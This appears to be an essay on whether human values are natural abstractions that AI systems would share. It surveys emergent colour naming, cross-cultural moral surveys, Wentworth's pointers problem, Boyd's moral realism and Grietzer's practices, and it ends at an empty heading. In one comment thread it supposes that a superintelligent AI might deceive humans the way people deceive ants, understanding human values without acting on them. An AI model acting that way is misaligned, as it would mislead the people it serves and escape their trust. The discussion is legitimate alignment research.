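In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game using words the networks had to invent. The resulting vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity in a very similar way to human languages. They conclude that this efficiency comes from communicating in separate words and does not require human biology. They may be right about efficiency, but the colour categories could still depend on human vision. In a similar experiment, *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility,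 Informativeness, and Complexity* gave its artificial agents colours in the same perceptual coordinates that Zaslavsky and colleagues used.

How a vocabulary passes between generations also seems to matter. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found that neural networks developed efficient, human-like color naming systems when they both communicated and learned from earlier learners. Neither process alone produced this result as clearly.

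Models trained on human data may not learn the same categories people use. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on pictures and text name typical colours much as people do but differ on others. The models commonly used 21 colour terms, compared with the 11 basic terms in human studies, and sometimes named the same colour differently on different objects.

### Words for relatives, places and quantities

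Studies of other vocabularies are less conclusive. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (Le, Lindeman and Alhama, 2025) examines words for relatives in English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese. Vietnamese, for example, has separate words for older and younger brothers, where English has one. Earlier work had assumed that people need to mention a given relative, such as a mother or a nephew, equally often in every culture. Le and colleagues instead estimated these needs separately for each language, which is an improvement because agents with different questions may have no reason to form the same concepts.

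Their measure of efficiency, however, says little about the categories. They prove that the listener's information loss L satisfies

L ≥ H(U) − C,

where H(U) is the uncertainty about which relative the speaker means and C is the complexity of the vocabulary. The two sides are equal whenever the listener knows how the speaker uses the words and how often each relative comes up. Even a language with one word for both grandmothers and nephews would then be optimal. An older measure by Kemp and Regier, which Le and colleagues describe, is more useful here because it counts the rules needed to define the terms. By that measure too, real kinship systems are close to the best trade-off.

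For spatial prepositions, *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that real translations are more efficient than random or altered ones.

In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) point out that it is often extremely difficult to establish that words in two languages mean exactly the same thing. They therefore look for properties that all words of a certain kind share. If some guests ate apple pie, some guests ate pie. If no guests ate pie, no guests ate apple pie. "An even number of guests" supports neither kind of inference, and one proposed universal is that no language has a simple word for "an even number of". A shared property like this is easier to establish than a shared concept, but it is much weaker evidence of convergence.

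### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They drew on biology and game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. Bravery and deference count as cooperative because displaying strength and submitting to it can settle a conflict without a fight. The theory predicts that no society considers any of these behaviours morally bad, except where they conflict with some greater form of cooperation.

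The data came from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' detailed descriptions of particular societies). The researchers used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. At least one trained ethnographer had stayed in each society for more than a year. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and recorded whether each described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had judged relevant.

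The coders' initial agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.14 for dividing resources to 0.75 for property. They then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, which left 962 moral judgements, 961 of them positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a sign of dominance.

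This is strong evidence that societies rarely condemn these behaviours in general, but weaker evidence that all societies approve of them. The researchers found approval of respect for property in 90% of the societies but of dividing disputed resources in only 15%, and the average society approved of 4.4 of the seven behaviours. Thin records probably explain some of these gaps, since better-documented societies tended to show approval of more behaviours. The records covered dividing resources in only nine societies. If a quarter of all societies condemned it, a random sample of nine would include none of those societies about 8% of the time.

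The coding rules also made approval easy to find, because they counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as positive. Curry and colleagues answer that coders sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph was relevant, but never about whether it was positive or negative. That answers the worry about careless coding, but not the one about what ethnographers chose to write down. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that databases of this kind have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples.

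### Objections to the theory

In comments published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralise matters that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and purity. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued that some norms make cooperation harder. For example, the ban on selling kidneys prevents exchanges that would benefit both sides.

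Curry and colleagues replied that many of these norms may concern cooperation. Rules about corpses protect public health, rules about sex regulate cooperation between partners, and people may refuse to kill cows because they regard them as family. Harmful norms may be side effects of strategies that usually work. Each explanation is possible, but a theory this flexible is hard to refute. The objections matter less for the survey itself, since people could approve of all seven behaviours even if morality includes much else.

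### Counting moral words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer count words and phrases in 9,653 paragraphs on ethics. They listed these for each of the seven values, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "split the difference" for fairness. The table compares the percentage of societies in which this method and the earlier hand-coding found each value.

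| Value | By hand, original 60 | By computer, original 60 | By computer, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (the computer also counted generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

Alfano and colleagues report that their program correctly predicted the hand-coding about 80% of the time. But only 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs they compared contained family values, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 94% of the time. Their program found 110 of the 138 but wrongly flagged another 469. Kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.25.

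They argue that the program probably makes similar errors in both groups of societies, so the true frequencies are probably similar too. This is plausible, but nobody had checked it by hand-coding the new societies. The method also gives praise and blame the same score, as with "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad", so it adds little to the earlier evidence that approval is universal.

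According to one ethnographer, the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. Several other societies admire daring thefts. Alfano and colleagues interpret such counter-examples as conflicts between values. That fits the thefts, where courage conflicts with respect for property, but the !Kung seem to lack the ideal of the brave fighter altogether.

### Shared approval, shared concepts and shared application

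People in two societies may approve of the same acts without having a concept that groups those acts. They may also have the same concept but apply it differently or give it a different priority. The ethnographic studies provide fairly good evidence that societies approve of the same acts, little evidence that they share concepts, and several examples of societies applying a concept differently.

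The researchers, not the societies, grouped the acts. Curry's category of family values includes caring for a frail relative, leaving property to one's children and avenging a relative's death. A society could approve of all three without regarding them as the same kind of thing. Some local concepts match the researchers' categories. The Kapauku of New Guinea call their idea of justice *uta-uta*, or "half-half", which their ethnographer thought very close to equity. Other concepts span more than one category. Filial piety, for example, combines family loyalty with deference.

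Kindness and honesty, which matter most for Grietzer's proposal, are not among the seven. Curry and colleagues leave honesty to future research. They found a lot of praise for sharing, but often couldn't code it because they couldn't tell whether the sharing was with relatives, group members or people in general. Their theory also predicts that care is not a distinct moral domain, since helping relatives and helping strangers have different evolutionary origins. People might still have a single concept of kindness, but this survey doesn't show that they do.

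Societies that approve of the same rule can apply it differently. The codebook defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", and one account of the Bedouin describes stealing an enemy's cattle as an exploit to be proud of. Two societies could therefore both condemn theft and still disagree about most cattle raids. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) likewise describes moral judgement as parochial and dependent on context.

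Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank the seven values, but they had the impression that some societies put family before group and others put group before family. The philosopher David Wong pointed out in his comment that rankings can differ even within one tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father.

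Smith and Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought equal shares fairer. Dividing pay between two workers is a central case of fairness, so Wentworth could not dismiss this disagreement as a boundary case, the way he did with whales and could with some other moral disagreements.

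The survey supports only the claim that ethnographers rarely record general disapproval of seven kinds of behaviour. Curry goes much further in a World Economic Forum article (2019), which quotes him as saying that "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code."

### What the data imply about other kinds of agent

The sixty societies are not sixty independent tests, because two societies may share a rule through common ancestry or because one learned it from the other. This is known as Galton's problem. For example, the sample includes both Serbs and Highland Scots, who share a Christian heritage. Curry and colleagues chose a sample designed to reduce the problem, but acknowledge that it does not remove it.

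Even completely isolated societies would share a human psychology. Curry's theory attributes morality partly to adaptations that social primates evolved over millions of years. If that is correct, the 60 societies are a single case with respect to those adaptations. Similarly, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik say that universals of meaning in language probably reflect shared features of human thought, communication and society.

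The reasoning from game theory may apply more widely than the survey's findings. Returning favours can benefit any agents that meet repeatedly, remember what happened and can withhold help. But helping relatives evolved because relatives share genes, so that argument does not apply to an agent without relatives.

The colour experiments suggest a way to test this, since they replaced human learners with networks but kept the communication task. A similar experiment on fairness could give artificial agents resources to divide but no human text to learn from. Researchers could then see whether separately trained groups developed a concept of fair division, and whether they agreed on what was fair when one agent had done more work.

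## Whether human values are natural abstractions

Artificial agents might form a concept of fair division without caring whether a division is fair. In 2021 Wentworth similarly distinguished the things people care about, such as trees, other people or liberty, from "human values" themselves. These values determine how much people care about each of these things and what they would give up for it. Two people can disagree about why liberty matters or how much safety it is worth, but they could hardly have that argument without sharing the concept of liberty.

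### Wentworth's estimates

In 2020 Wentworth thought it about 70% likely that neural networks and many other systems trained to predict the world would form a simple representation of human values. In late 2021 he explained that by "human values" he had meant the things people care about, and raised the figure to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are a natural abstraction in their own right, mainly because values seem to differ so much between distant cultures.

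As a quick test for natural abstractions, Wentworth has also checked whether people can usually grasp a concept from a few examples without a formal definition. He thought human values obviously passed, but only humans take this test, so it may pick out concepts that are natural only to humans. People can also grasp the idea of something that cannot exist. For example, most people understand what a perfectly fair voting rule would be, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Wentworth accepted this example when a reader raised it. "What humanity wants" could be similar, with each person's wishes fairly clear but no consistent way to combine them.

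*The Plan*, Wentworth's research update from the end of 2025, gives no new figure. He still hopes to find a good target among an AI system's concepts and direct the system's planning towards it. The evidence about values has not grown much either. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticises work on natural latents for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs and biased coins and very rarely discussing "friendship", "loyalty" or "goodness". The 85% figure is therefore an informed guess, and it seems better supported for concepts of physical things, such as trees, than for values such as liberty.

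### The pointers problem

Even the things people care about can be hard to convey to another agent. In a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth models a person as choosing the action *a* that maximises

E[u(Z) | a],

where Z stands for the variables in her model of the world, u is how much she values each state of those variables, and E is an average over the states she considers possible. Most of these variables are latent. She sees a smile and infers that someone is happy, but she values the happiness, and a smile that hides pain does not satisfy her. She also values the happiness of people she will never meet.

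Suppose an AI system tries to learn u by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a massacre is taking place in a remote country. She gives a low rank to the worlds whose pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice the massacre in the others. The system may conclude that she objects to seeing evidence of massacres rather than to the massacres themselves. It could ask her to rank its possible actions instead, but she can't foresee all their effects, and her model of the world may be unable to represent some of them, just as a medieval farmer's couldn't represent genetic engineering. The system can't learn everything from her behaviour either, because her behaviour doesn't reveal her concern for people her choices can't affect.

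These failures occur because u applies only to variables in her own model. If the system adopts her model, it also adopts her mistakes about the world. If it uses a better model, some of her variables may have no counterpart in it. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, each of her variables corresponds to in the world or in another agent's model. Wentworth expects a solution for "tree" because any agent can discover that examining one tree gives information about others.

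Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem solves part of the problem. If the agents make the same predictions, it guarantees a counterpart for any latent variable that can be read off several parts of the world. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers the opposite extreme, in which a faithful translation of human concepts might be too long to fit inside the AI system, making it impossible to fully align the system with human values.

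Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI alignment, wrote in 2024 that an AI system might well have a concept of electrons, but that its concepts would differ more from human ones where they concern possible actions, and most where they are *reflective*, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective because it depends on who is trying to understand. Yudkowsky thinks human values are heavily reflective, such as wanting to be happy and to have some control over one's own future, whereas a robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the universe would have almost no reflective values.

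One reply is that an AI system can hardly predict people without modelling what they want. Someone predicting students' mistakes in a mathematics problem does better if she knows the right answer. Similarly, a system predicting people's muddled statements about their ideals may do better with a clear concept of those ideals. This is a good reason to expect a capable system to have some concept of human values, reflective or not. But the commenter who proposed this argument saw little reason to expect the system's own values to resemble the ones it had modelled.

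### Too many candidates

Such a system might have several concepts of human values. Charlie Steiner argues in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* that people describe one another in many different ways, and that more than one of the resulting abstractions is called "human values". If none of them is natural, people and AI systems may have no such concept in common. If one is natural, most of the others probably are too, perhaps without sharp boundaries between them. An engineer must then use examples to pick out the right one, which takes more care the more similar the concepts are.

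Commenters on Wentworth's 2025 post *What Is the Alignment Problem* disagreed about what counts as a value. They discussed a man who stays in bed past his alarm because it is comfortable, although he will probably miss his train and have to walk to work in cold rain. One commenter argued that the man desires to stay in bed but does not value it, because a value must also appeal to him when he thinks about himself acting on it. Another thought the man had two conflicting values. Wentworth defines values as what a person's brain infers to be the sources of its reward signals, often sources only distantly connected to those signals. On his definition, even scratching an itchy nose serves a minor value.

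*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares a person's values, which they learn about through reward signals, to an unfamiliar object in a computer-generated video. The object exists only in the video, but viewers can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. The comparison shows that people can be wrong about their own values and learn more about them. It does not show that different people's values are alike, because each person learns from their own reward signals.

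The choice of definition matters in practice. The first commenter would be content for an AI system to stop his nose from itching, but not for it to remove his desire for children. All these notions help to predict what people do and say, so a system that understood people well would probably have them all.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, and that AI systems will mostly use the most natural ones. A concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning methods favour it and the easier it is to find in an efficient model of the universe. The post defines "ideal values" as the part of human values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. Its guess is that the most natural concept close to ideal values is a minimal version of them, containing only what different models of these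 values have in common. A reader objected that this concedes Steiner's point, because the system would then learn something other than the intended target. The author answered that the minimal version would be safe to optimise, but gave no argument for this.

The reader seems to be right. Degrees of naturalness may shorten the list of candidates, but they rank concepts by how much each helps a learner predict the world. By that measure, the best concept for predicting the man in bed may be what he tends to do. The candidates may also have too little in common to act on. They all imply that he likes warmth and would rather not walk in the rain, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should wake him.

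### When a value loses its object

Ghosts are Wentworth's example of a variable that corresponds to nothing in the world. Suppose a woman leaves bread on her grandfather's grave every evening because she wants his ghost to be content. For years at a time the bread is usually gone by morning, which she takes as a sign that he is content, and then for years it mostly stays there and she worries. Her neighbour doesn't believe in ghosts and thinks the bread disappears when a fox is living nearby. The woman and her neighbour give the same probability to every possible sequence of mornings with and without bread.

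The ghost's contentment is close to a natural latent between one month and the next, so the neighbour's model must contain a counterpart, which is whether a fox is living nearby. This counterpart predicts everything about the bread that the woman's concept does, but it leaves out what she cared about, since she never wanted a fox to live nearby.

Suppose she comes to agree with her neighbour. She could decide that there is nothing left to care about and stop visiting the grave. She could become attached to the fox and go on feeding it. Or she could conclude that she had really wanted to honour her grandfather, and tend the grave without leaving bread. Facts about foxes or ghosts don't settle which she should choose. Demski, whose earlier posts gave the pointers problem its name, argued that nobody should impose a solution from outside, because how to handle such a case depends on the person's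 own preferences. This is sensible, but she may not have formed the relevant preference yet. Her sister could have held the same belief in the ghost, given it up for the same reason, and chosen differently.

Most values are less exposed than this one. Someone who wanted a warm house in 1780 could keep wanting the same thing after physicists abandoned the caloric theory of heat. Some values even seem made for new circumstances. *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay from 2025, gives the example of valuing parliamentary government. People with this value want a parliament to decide, even about matters nobody has thought of yet, and don't have to want any particular law or budget. But if the parliament cannot understand a powerful new technology, the people who do understand it will decide instead. A value of this kind lasts only as long as the process it favours can absorb new ideas.

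### Whether values become more systematic

An agent's values can also change while the things it values still exist. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, uses the term *value systematisation* for the process by which an agent comes to see its values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to progress in science. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with theology, that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings. Darwin's theory explained this concept of fitness and also changed it.

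Suppose a woman believes that lying is wrong and that hurting friends is wrong. A friend who plans to quit his job to write asks what she thinks of his novel, which is terrible. Her two rules conflict, and neither settles which takes priority. She might decide that both follow from respect for people's ability to run their own lives, and that she should therefore tell him the truth. But this also changes her idea of honesty. She used to think keeping quiet was acceptable because it wasn't a lie, and now she thinks it is disrespectful. Ngo describes a trade-off in which an agent can either keep its original values and accept that they give no clear answer in many cases, or simplify them and accept that they may change a great deal.

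A critic in the comments argued that Ngo had treated several different processes as one. If somebody wants a certain gear to turn once a minute, learning what the gear does in the whole machine gives her no reason to want anything else. An agent with a perfect model of the world who loved only Alice and Bob might promote economic growth, but only as a means of helping them. The critic held that an agent changes a value because its model was wrong or because the value conflicts with another, and that finding a more general description is not enough.

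Ngo agreed about the agent with the perfect model, but real agents have incomplete models. Suppose the gear repairs itself until none of its original atoms are left. Its owner must decide what counts as the same gear, and may find it simpler to care about whichever gear drives the piston. The critic replied that the owner would then have discovered what her value was, not changed it. This distinction hardly matters to another agent who wants to share her value, because what she said and did before the question arose may not have shown which answer she would give.

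Their other disagreement, about how strong the pressure towards simplicity is, matters more. Ngo expects agents to systematise to the extent that they value simplicity or want clear preferences across a wide range of situations. The critic pointed out that the simplest values are no values at all, so an agent's wish for simplicity must compete with everything else it wants. Another commenter asked why an agent with two conflicting values shouldn't just follow whichever feels stronger at the time, as people often do. Expertise can also develop away from simple rules. A third commenter quoted a chess player who began with fixed rules about the worth of each piece and learned so many exceptions that he came to judge pieces by their relations to one another.

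Systematisation is therefore plausible for agents that must justify their decisions in many unfamiliar situations, but doubtful as a general law. It would also give the natural abstraction hypothesis only limited support, because the simple, broad values on which different minds could converge may be far from what people originally valued. For example, the woman with two rules could just as well have concluded that both serve to reduce suffering, and told her friend that she loved the novel.

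### Boyd's cluster of human goods

The philosopher Richard Boyd's 1988 essay "How to Be a Moral Realist" proposes a different source of unity. Boyd starts from things that satisfy important human needs, such as health, love, friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, and the enjoyment of art and play. He thinks these goods tend to occur together because each helps to sustain the others, and because habits and institutions such as mutual respect, education and democracy support them all. He calls this mutual support *homeostasis*, after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. For Boyd, moral goodness is the cluster of goods plus whatever sustains it, and an action is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens their mutual support.

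Bloomfield, in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing*, names Boyd's account as a notable exception to philosophers' long reluctance to connect moral realism directly with biology. Biological species show why the account is attractive. No single feature defines a dog, but the features of dogs occur together for causal reasons, so any careful observer has grounds to group dogs together. If human goods cluster in the same way, an observer from another planet could discover the cluster without sharing any human needs.

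Whether human goods reinforce one another is an empirical question. People can be healthy and lonely, and a close-knit village can leave its members with little control over their own lives. Even if the goods do form such a cluster, it need not be a natural latent. Suppose health helps people keep their friends, and friends help people stay healthy. Health and friendship would still be dependent once we knew how well a town was doing overall, because each affects the other directly. We also could not tell how well the town was doing from health alone unless the goods were very closely linked. Boyd's goodness could be a useful concept for many observers even if Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not guarantee that they share it.

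Boyd also needs to explain why the word "good" refers to this cluster. He argues that a word refers to whatever regulates its use, so that what people say with the word tends to become approximately true of that thing over time. Chemists had many false beliefs about water, but they were still talking about H₂O because they kept encountering it and correcting their beliefs against it. On this account, moral beliefs improve in the same way, as people find out which arrangements satisfy human needs.

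### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991 the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this theory of reference by adapting a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Its inhabitants use the word "water" to refer to XYZ. If a visitor from Earth points to a glass of XYZ and says "that isn't water", and a local says "yes, it is", both are right, because they mean different things by the word.

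In Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, Twin Earthlings use the words "good" and "right" much as people on Earth do, to decide how to act, and they usually do what they judge to be right. But a different property regulates their use of the words. Horgan and Timmons suppose that the property on Earth concerns the consequences of actions, while the one on Twin Earth concerns duties that hold whatever the consequences. They explain the difference by temperament, since Twin Earthlings feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily than Earthlings do.

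Suppose a doctor breaks a promise to one patient to save two others. An Earthling says this was right and a Twin Earthling says it was wrong. Most readers feel that the two disagree, and that learning about the two properties would not end their argument the way a chemistry lesson would end the argument about water. But Boyd's theory implies that they do not contradict each other, just as the two people with the glass do not. Horgan and Timmons conclude that what regulates the use of a moral word does not fix its meaning. The two players who disagreed about how to divide their earnings after unequal work are a small real case of the same kind.

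Defenders of Boyd can answer that people may disagree about what to do even if their words have different meanings. The Earthling wants doctors to break such promises, the Twin Earthling wants doctors to keep them, and they cannot both get their way. This reply is plausible, but on this account they disagree because they want different things, not because either has failed to understand something. Janice Dowell replies more sceptically that readers' intuitions about an imaginary community's words are poor evidence for how real moral words get their meaning.

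Moral Twin Earth does not undermine the idea that the two clusters are natural abstractions. Each community could study the other, learn its concept and predict its verdicts perfectly. Both communities would then have both concepts and still disagree about the doctor. Bloomfield's own theory leads to a similar result. He bases moral norms on biological function and holds that each species has its own form of flourishing. An intelligent creature of another species could therefore understand human flourishing completely and still have a different form to pursue.

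### Having a value without acting on it

Even a shared concept of honesty can leave open whom it applies to. In the comments on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, one reader asked whether a person who sets an ant trap is being dishonest. The trap deceives the ants, which carry the poison home as food, but few people would call it dishonest, because they do not regard ants as beings they communicate with. The reader worried that a superintelligent AI system might think of humans the same way. Another pointed out that an ambush in war also deceives the enemy, but people consider it much worse to lure soldiers into a trap with a white flag, since both sides want surrender to remain possible. A third noted that the word "dishonest" already implies that the deception is bad. A system might therefore agree with people about which acts deceive without accepting that judgement.

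Boyd's theory allows for this gap. He thinks recognising what is good normally motivates people because they are capable of sympathy, but it need not motivate every possible thinker. A being without sympathy could know which acts sustain the cluster of human goods and have no wish to perform them.

The gap may also be hard to close by adding a motive to a finished mind. *Ah Motiva 2* argues that human values are spread through many parts of a mind. A friendship, for example, consists partly of noticing the friend in a crowd and enjoying activities that go better with the friend. These habits can revive a friendship that has begun to fade. A mind that had the concept of the friend without these habits would lack most of what keeps the friendship going.

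In the comments on *The Plan*, a critic made the same objection to Wentworth's hope of redirecting an AI system's planning. Another commenter replied that people can easily imagine having other goals and plan for them almost as well as for their own, so the ability to plan must be largely separate from what a person wants. The critic agreed that this works for about ten minutes at a time, but doubted that it would work for decades. He imagined editing the mind of someone stranded on an island with plenty of food, so that she would spend much of the next 50 years on one hard mathematical problem. To solve it, she must be free to ask which questions are worth pursuing, and sooner or later she will ask why she is working on this one. False memories of a promised reward might keep her going, but then a real reward would probably have worked as well. The critic also considered making her fascinated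 by the problem, but she would first need to know a good deal of mathematics.

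## Concepts that sustain themselves when people act on them

The woman on the island might keep working for decades if doing mathematics kept giving her reasons to continue. Each proof would raise new questions and make her better at answering them. Grietzer argues in his 2026 essay in The Gradient that many of the things people value most, including mathematics, art and friendship, work like this. He thinks virtues such as kindness and honesty do too.

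He starts from a puzzle about what people who live well are aiming at. When two friends talk openly, they usually hope to become closer, so the conversation is partly a means to friendship. It is also part of the friendship itself, because talking openly is much of what friendship consists of. The formula "promote x x-ingly" is meant to cover both roles. Friends promote their friendship by acting as friends, and a mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well.

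### What counts as a practice

Grietzer calls such activities practices, a term he takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre defined a practice as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards gain goods that only the activity offers, and they extend both their abilities and their idea of what those goods are.

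The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains the idea with MacIntyre's example of a child who learns chess because an adult gives her candy for playing and more for winning. As long as she wants only the candy, she has a reason to cheat whenever she can. Later she may come to enjoy the skills particular to chess, and then cheating would deprive her of what she plays for. Candy is an *external* good, which she could get in many other ways, while the skills are *internal* goods, which she can get only by playing. External goods such as money and fame belong to whoever wins them, but a well-played game benefits both players and anyone who studies it.

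A newcomer to chess has to accept its existing standards and cannot become a grandmaster just by claiming the title. Experienced players can help to change the standards, but only as members of the practice. MacIntyre concludes that every practice needs honesty, courage and justice. Chess players could not teach or judge one another, for example, if they lied about each other's play.

Grietzer defines a practice more causally, as a network of actions, dispositions, standards and resources in which actions that score high by the standards reliably lead to more high-scoring actions. In chess, for example, other players learn from a brilliant game and play better themselves. MacIntyre's definition already includes a general effect of this kind, because people extend their abilities by trying to meet the standards. Grietzer ties the effect to high-scoring actions in particular, so one could in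 principle test his version by comparing the effects of good and bad games.

### Good mathematics that leads to more

Grietzer's main example is research mathematics as the Fields medallist Terence Tao describes it in *What is good mathematics?* (2007). Tao lists 21 qualities that can make mathematics good, including rigour, elegance, depth, usefulness, clear exposition and good taste in problems. Mathematicians disagree on how to weigh them, and Tao thinks this is healthy, because a field that pursues only one or two tends to stagnate. He imagines one field that keeps finding shorter proofs of classical results but produces nothing new, and another with many astounding conjectures and no hope of proving any of them.

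Tao also observes that mathematics that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to more mathematics that is good in other ways. He tentatively conjectures that the qualities on his list are all aspects of a single underlying notion of good mathematics.

His case study is Szemerédi's theorem, which concerns evenly spaced runs of numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. According to the theorem, any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, however small, contains such runs of every length. Klaus Roth had proved this for runs of three by an elegant use of Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves. Endre Szemerédi proved it for every length in 1975, with an intricate argument that included a new way of approximating huge networks by simple ones. This method turned out to have many uses elsewhere. Hillel Furstenberg then found a completely different proof based on the long-run behaviour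 of moving systems, Timothy Gowers extended Roth's approach, and several others found a proof using generalised networks.

None of the four proofs applied to the prime numbers, which are too sparse. Tao and Ben Green combined ideas from several of them to prove that the primes also contain evenly spaced runs of every length. They used a construction from a retracted paper, whose error did not affect the part they needed.

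One successful example cannot establish Tao's conjecture, especially since he chose it to illustrate the conjecture. His article also includes a case that fits the conjecture less well, Saharon Shelah's proof of a related theorem. Tao calls the proof "brilliantly creative", but Shelah's ideas had not yet become part of the rest of the subject. Tao expected that they would. He may have been right, but if an isolated achievement can always lead to further work later, no single case can count against the conjecture. A better test would take a large sample of results that mathematicians admired when they appeared, and compare what they led to with what less admired results led to.

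### The material efficacy condition

Grietzer extracts five conditions from Tao's account. He regards them as necessary for mathematical excellence but not as a full definition.

- **A.** Excellence is a property of particular pieces of mathematical activity.
- **B.** A piece of work is excellent partly because it builds on earlier excellent work.
- **C.** It is excellent partly because it reliably tends to bring about later excellent work that builds on it.
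- **D.** Excellent work usually has more local and measurable merits, such as elegant proofs, clear exposition and strong theorems.
- **E.** In a given field at a given time, excellence goes together with some of these merits more closely than with others.

Condition E allows for differences between fields. A young field may benefit most from bold conjectures, and a mature one from simpler proofs of its main theorems.

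He also requires that, in ordinary circumstances, if someone takes the most excellent mathematical action open to her, the total excellence one can expect in later mathematics is about as high as it would be with any other action she could take.

For example, suppose a mathematician could develop a new method (x = 9, F = 40), tidy up an old proof (x = 5, F = 15), or spend the year persuading a government to fund more mathematicians (F = 200). The requirement is satisfied because, of the two mathematical actions, the new method has both the higher x and the higher F. Lobbying would do more for mathematics, but it isn't in M because it is not a mathematical action.

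Grietzer calls this the *material efficacy condition*. A practice satisfies it if some property promotes itself in this way and also goes together with many local merits. He holds that "mathematical excellence" refers to something only if such a property exists. Otherwise the phrase would refer to nothing, like "caloric".

A property that meets both conditions C and D might not exist, so the condition is not true by definition, even though condition C already makes the tendency to produce excellent work part of excellence. Suppose elegant and deep papers inspired no later work, while dull tables of calculations inspired nearly all later progress. Defining excellence as elegance and depth would then fail condition C, and defining it as whatever inspires later work would fail condition D. Condition D also excludes trivial cases such as chain letters, which are very good at producing more chain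 letters but have no other merits.

But the claim about reference seems too strong. Around 1900 a fine poem in Latin probably led to few others, because fewer and fewer people could read Latin. Classicists can still tell which Latin poems of that time were excellent. Grietzer could answer that they learned the standard from an earlier period, when good Latin verse inspired more. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the condition into a claim about how a concept arose. People could then go on using the concept long after the practice had stopped sustaining itself.

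A second difficulty, which Grietzer acknowledges, is that more than one property might meet the condition. Corfield (2007), in *Why Do I Bother?*, raised a similar point about Tao's account when he noted that mathematicians can tell rival stories about the same material. Pierre Cartier described how two modern ideas of space, one from Alain Connes and the other from Alexander Grothendieck, fit together. Connes objected that his approach reveals stable properties that are not apparent in Grothendieck's. If each approach keeps producing work that is excellent by its own standard, both standards meet the condition. The condition would then explain why a standard lasts, but it would not show that separate communities would arrive at the same one, which a natural abstraction also requires.

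### When usefulness counts in favour of a value

If concepts of excellence depend on such causal links, then discovering the links should affect what people value. Suppose somebody values freedom and learns that free people are usually more comfortable, healthier and longer-lived. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, would conclude that freedom is only a means to these other goods, and that counting it separately would count the same good twice. If freedom promotes both these goods and more freedom, Grietzer instead takes this as evidence that "freedom" picks out something real and worth caring about for its own sake.

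Grietzer thinks this explains how people defend what they love. Physicists often justify research on quantum mechanics by listing the technologies that came from it, but they don't mean that the technologies are its only value. He thinks the list shows that the research belongs to a larger whole whose parts help one another. The human goods in Boyd's cluster help one another in a similar way.

This is probably a good description of how physicists argue, but the inference goes too far. Sleep promotes health, good moods and good work, and each of these promotes better sleep. Yet most people would gladly take a pill that replaced sleep if it had no side effects. Causal links like these are evidence that a concept is useful for explaining people's lives, and perhaps that it will last, but they don't settle whether anyone should value the thing for itself.

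### Influence through good work only

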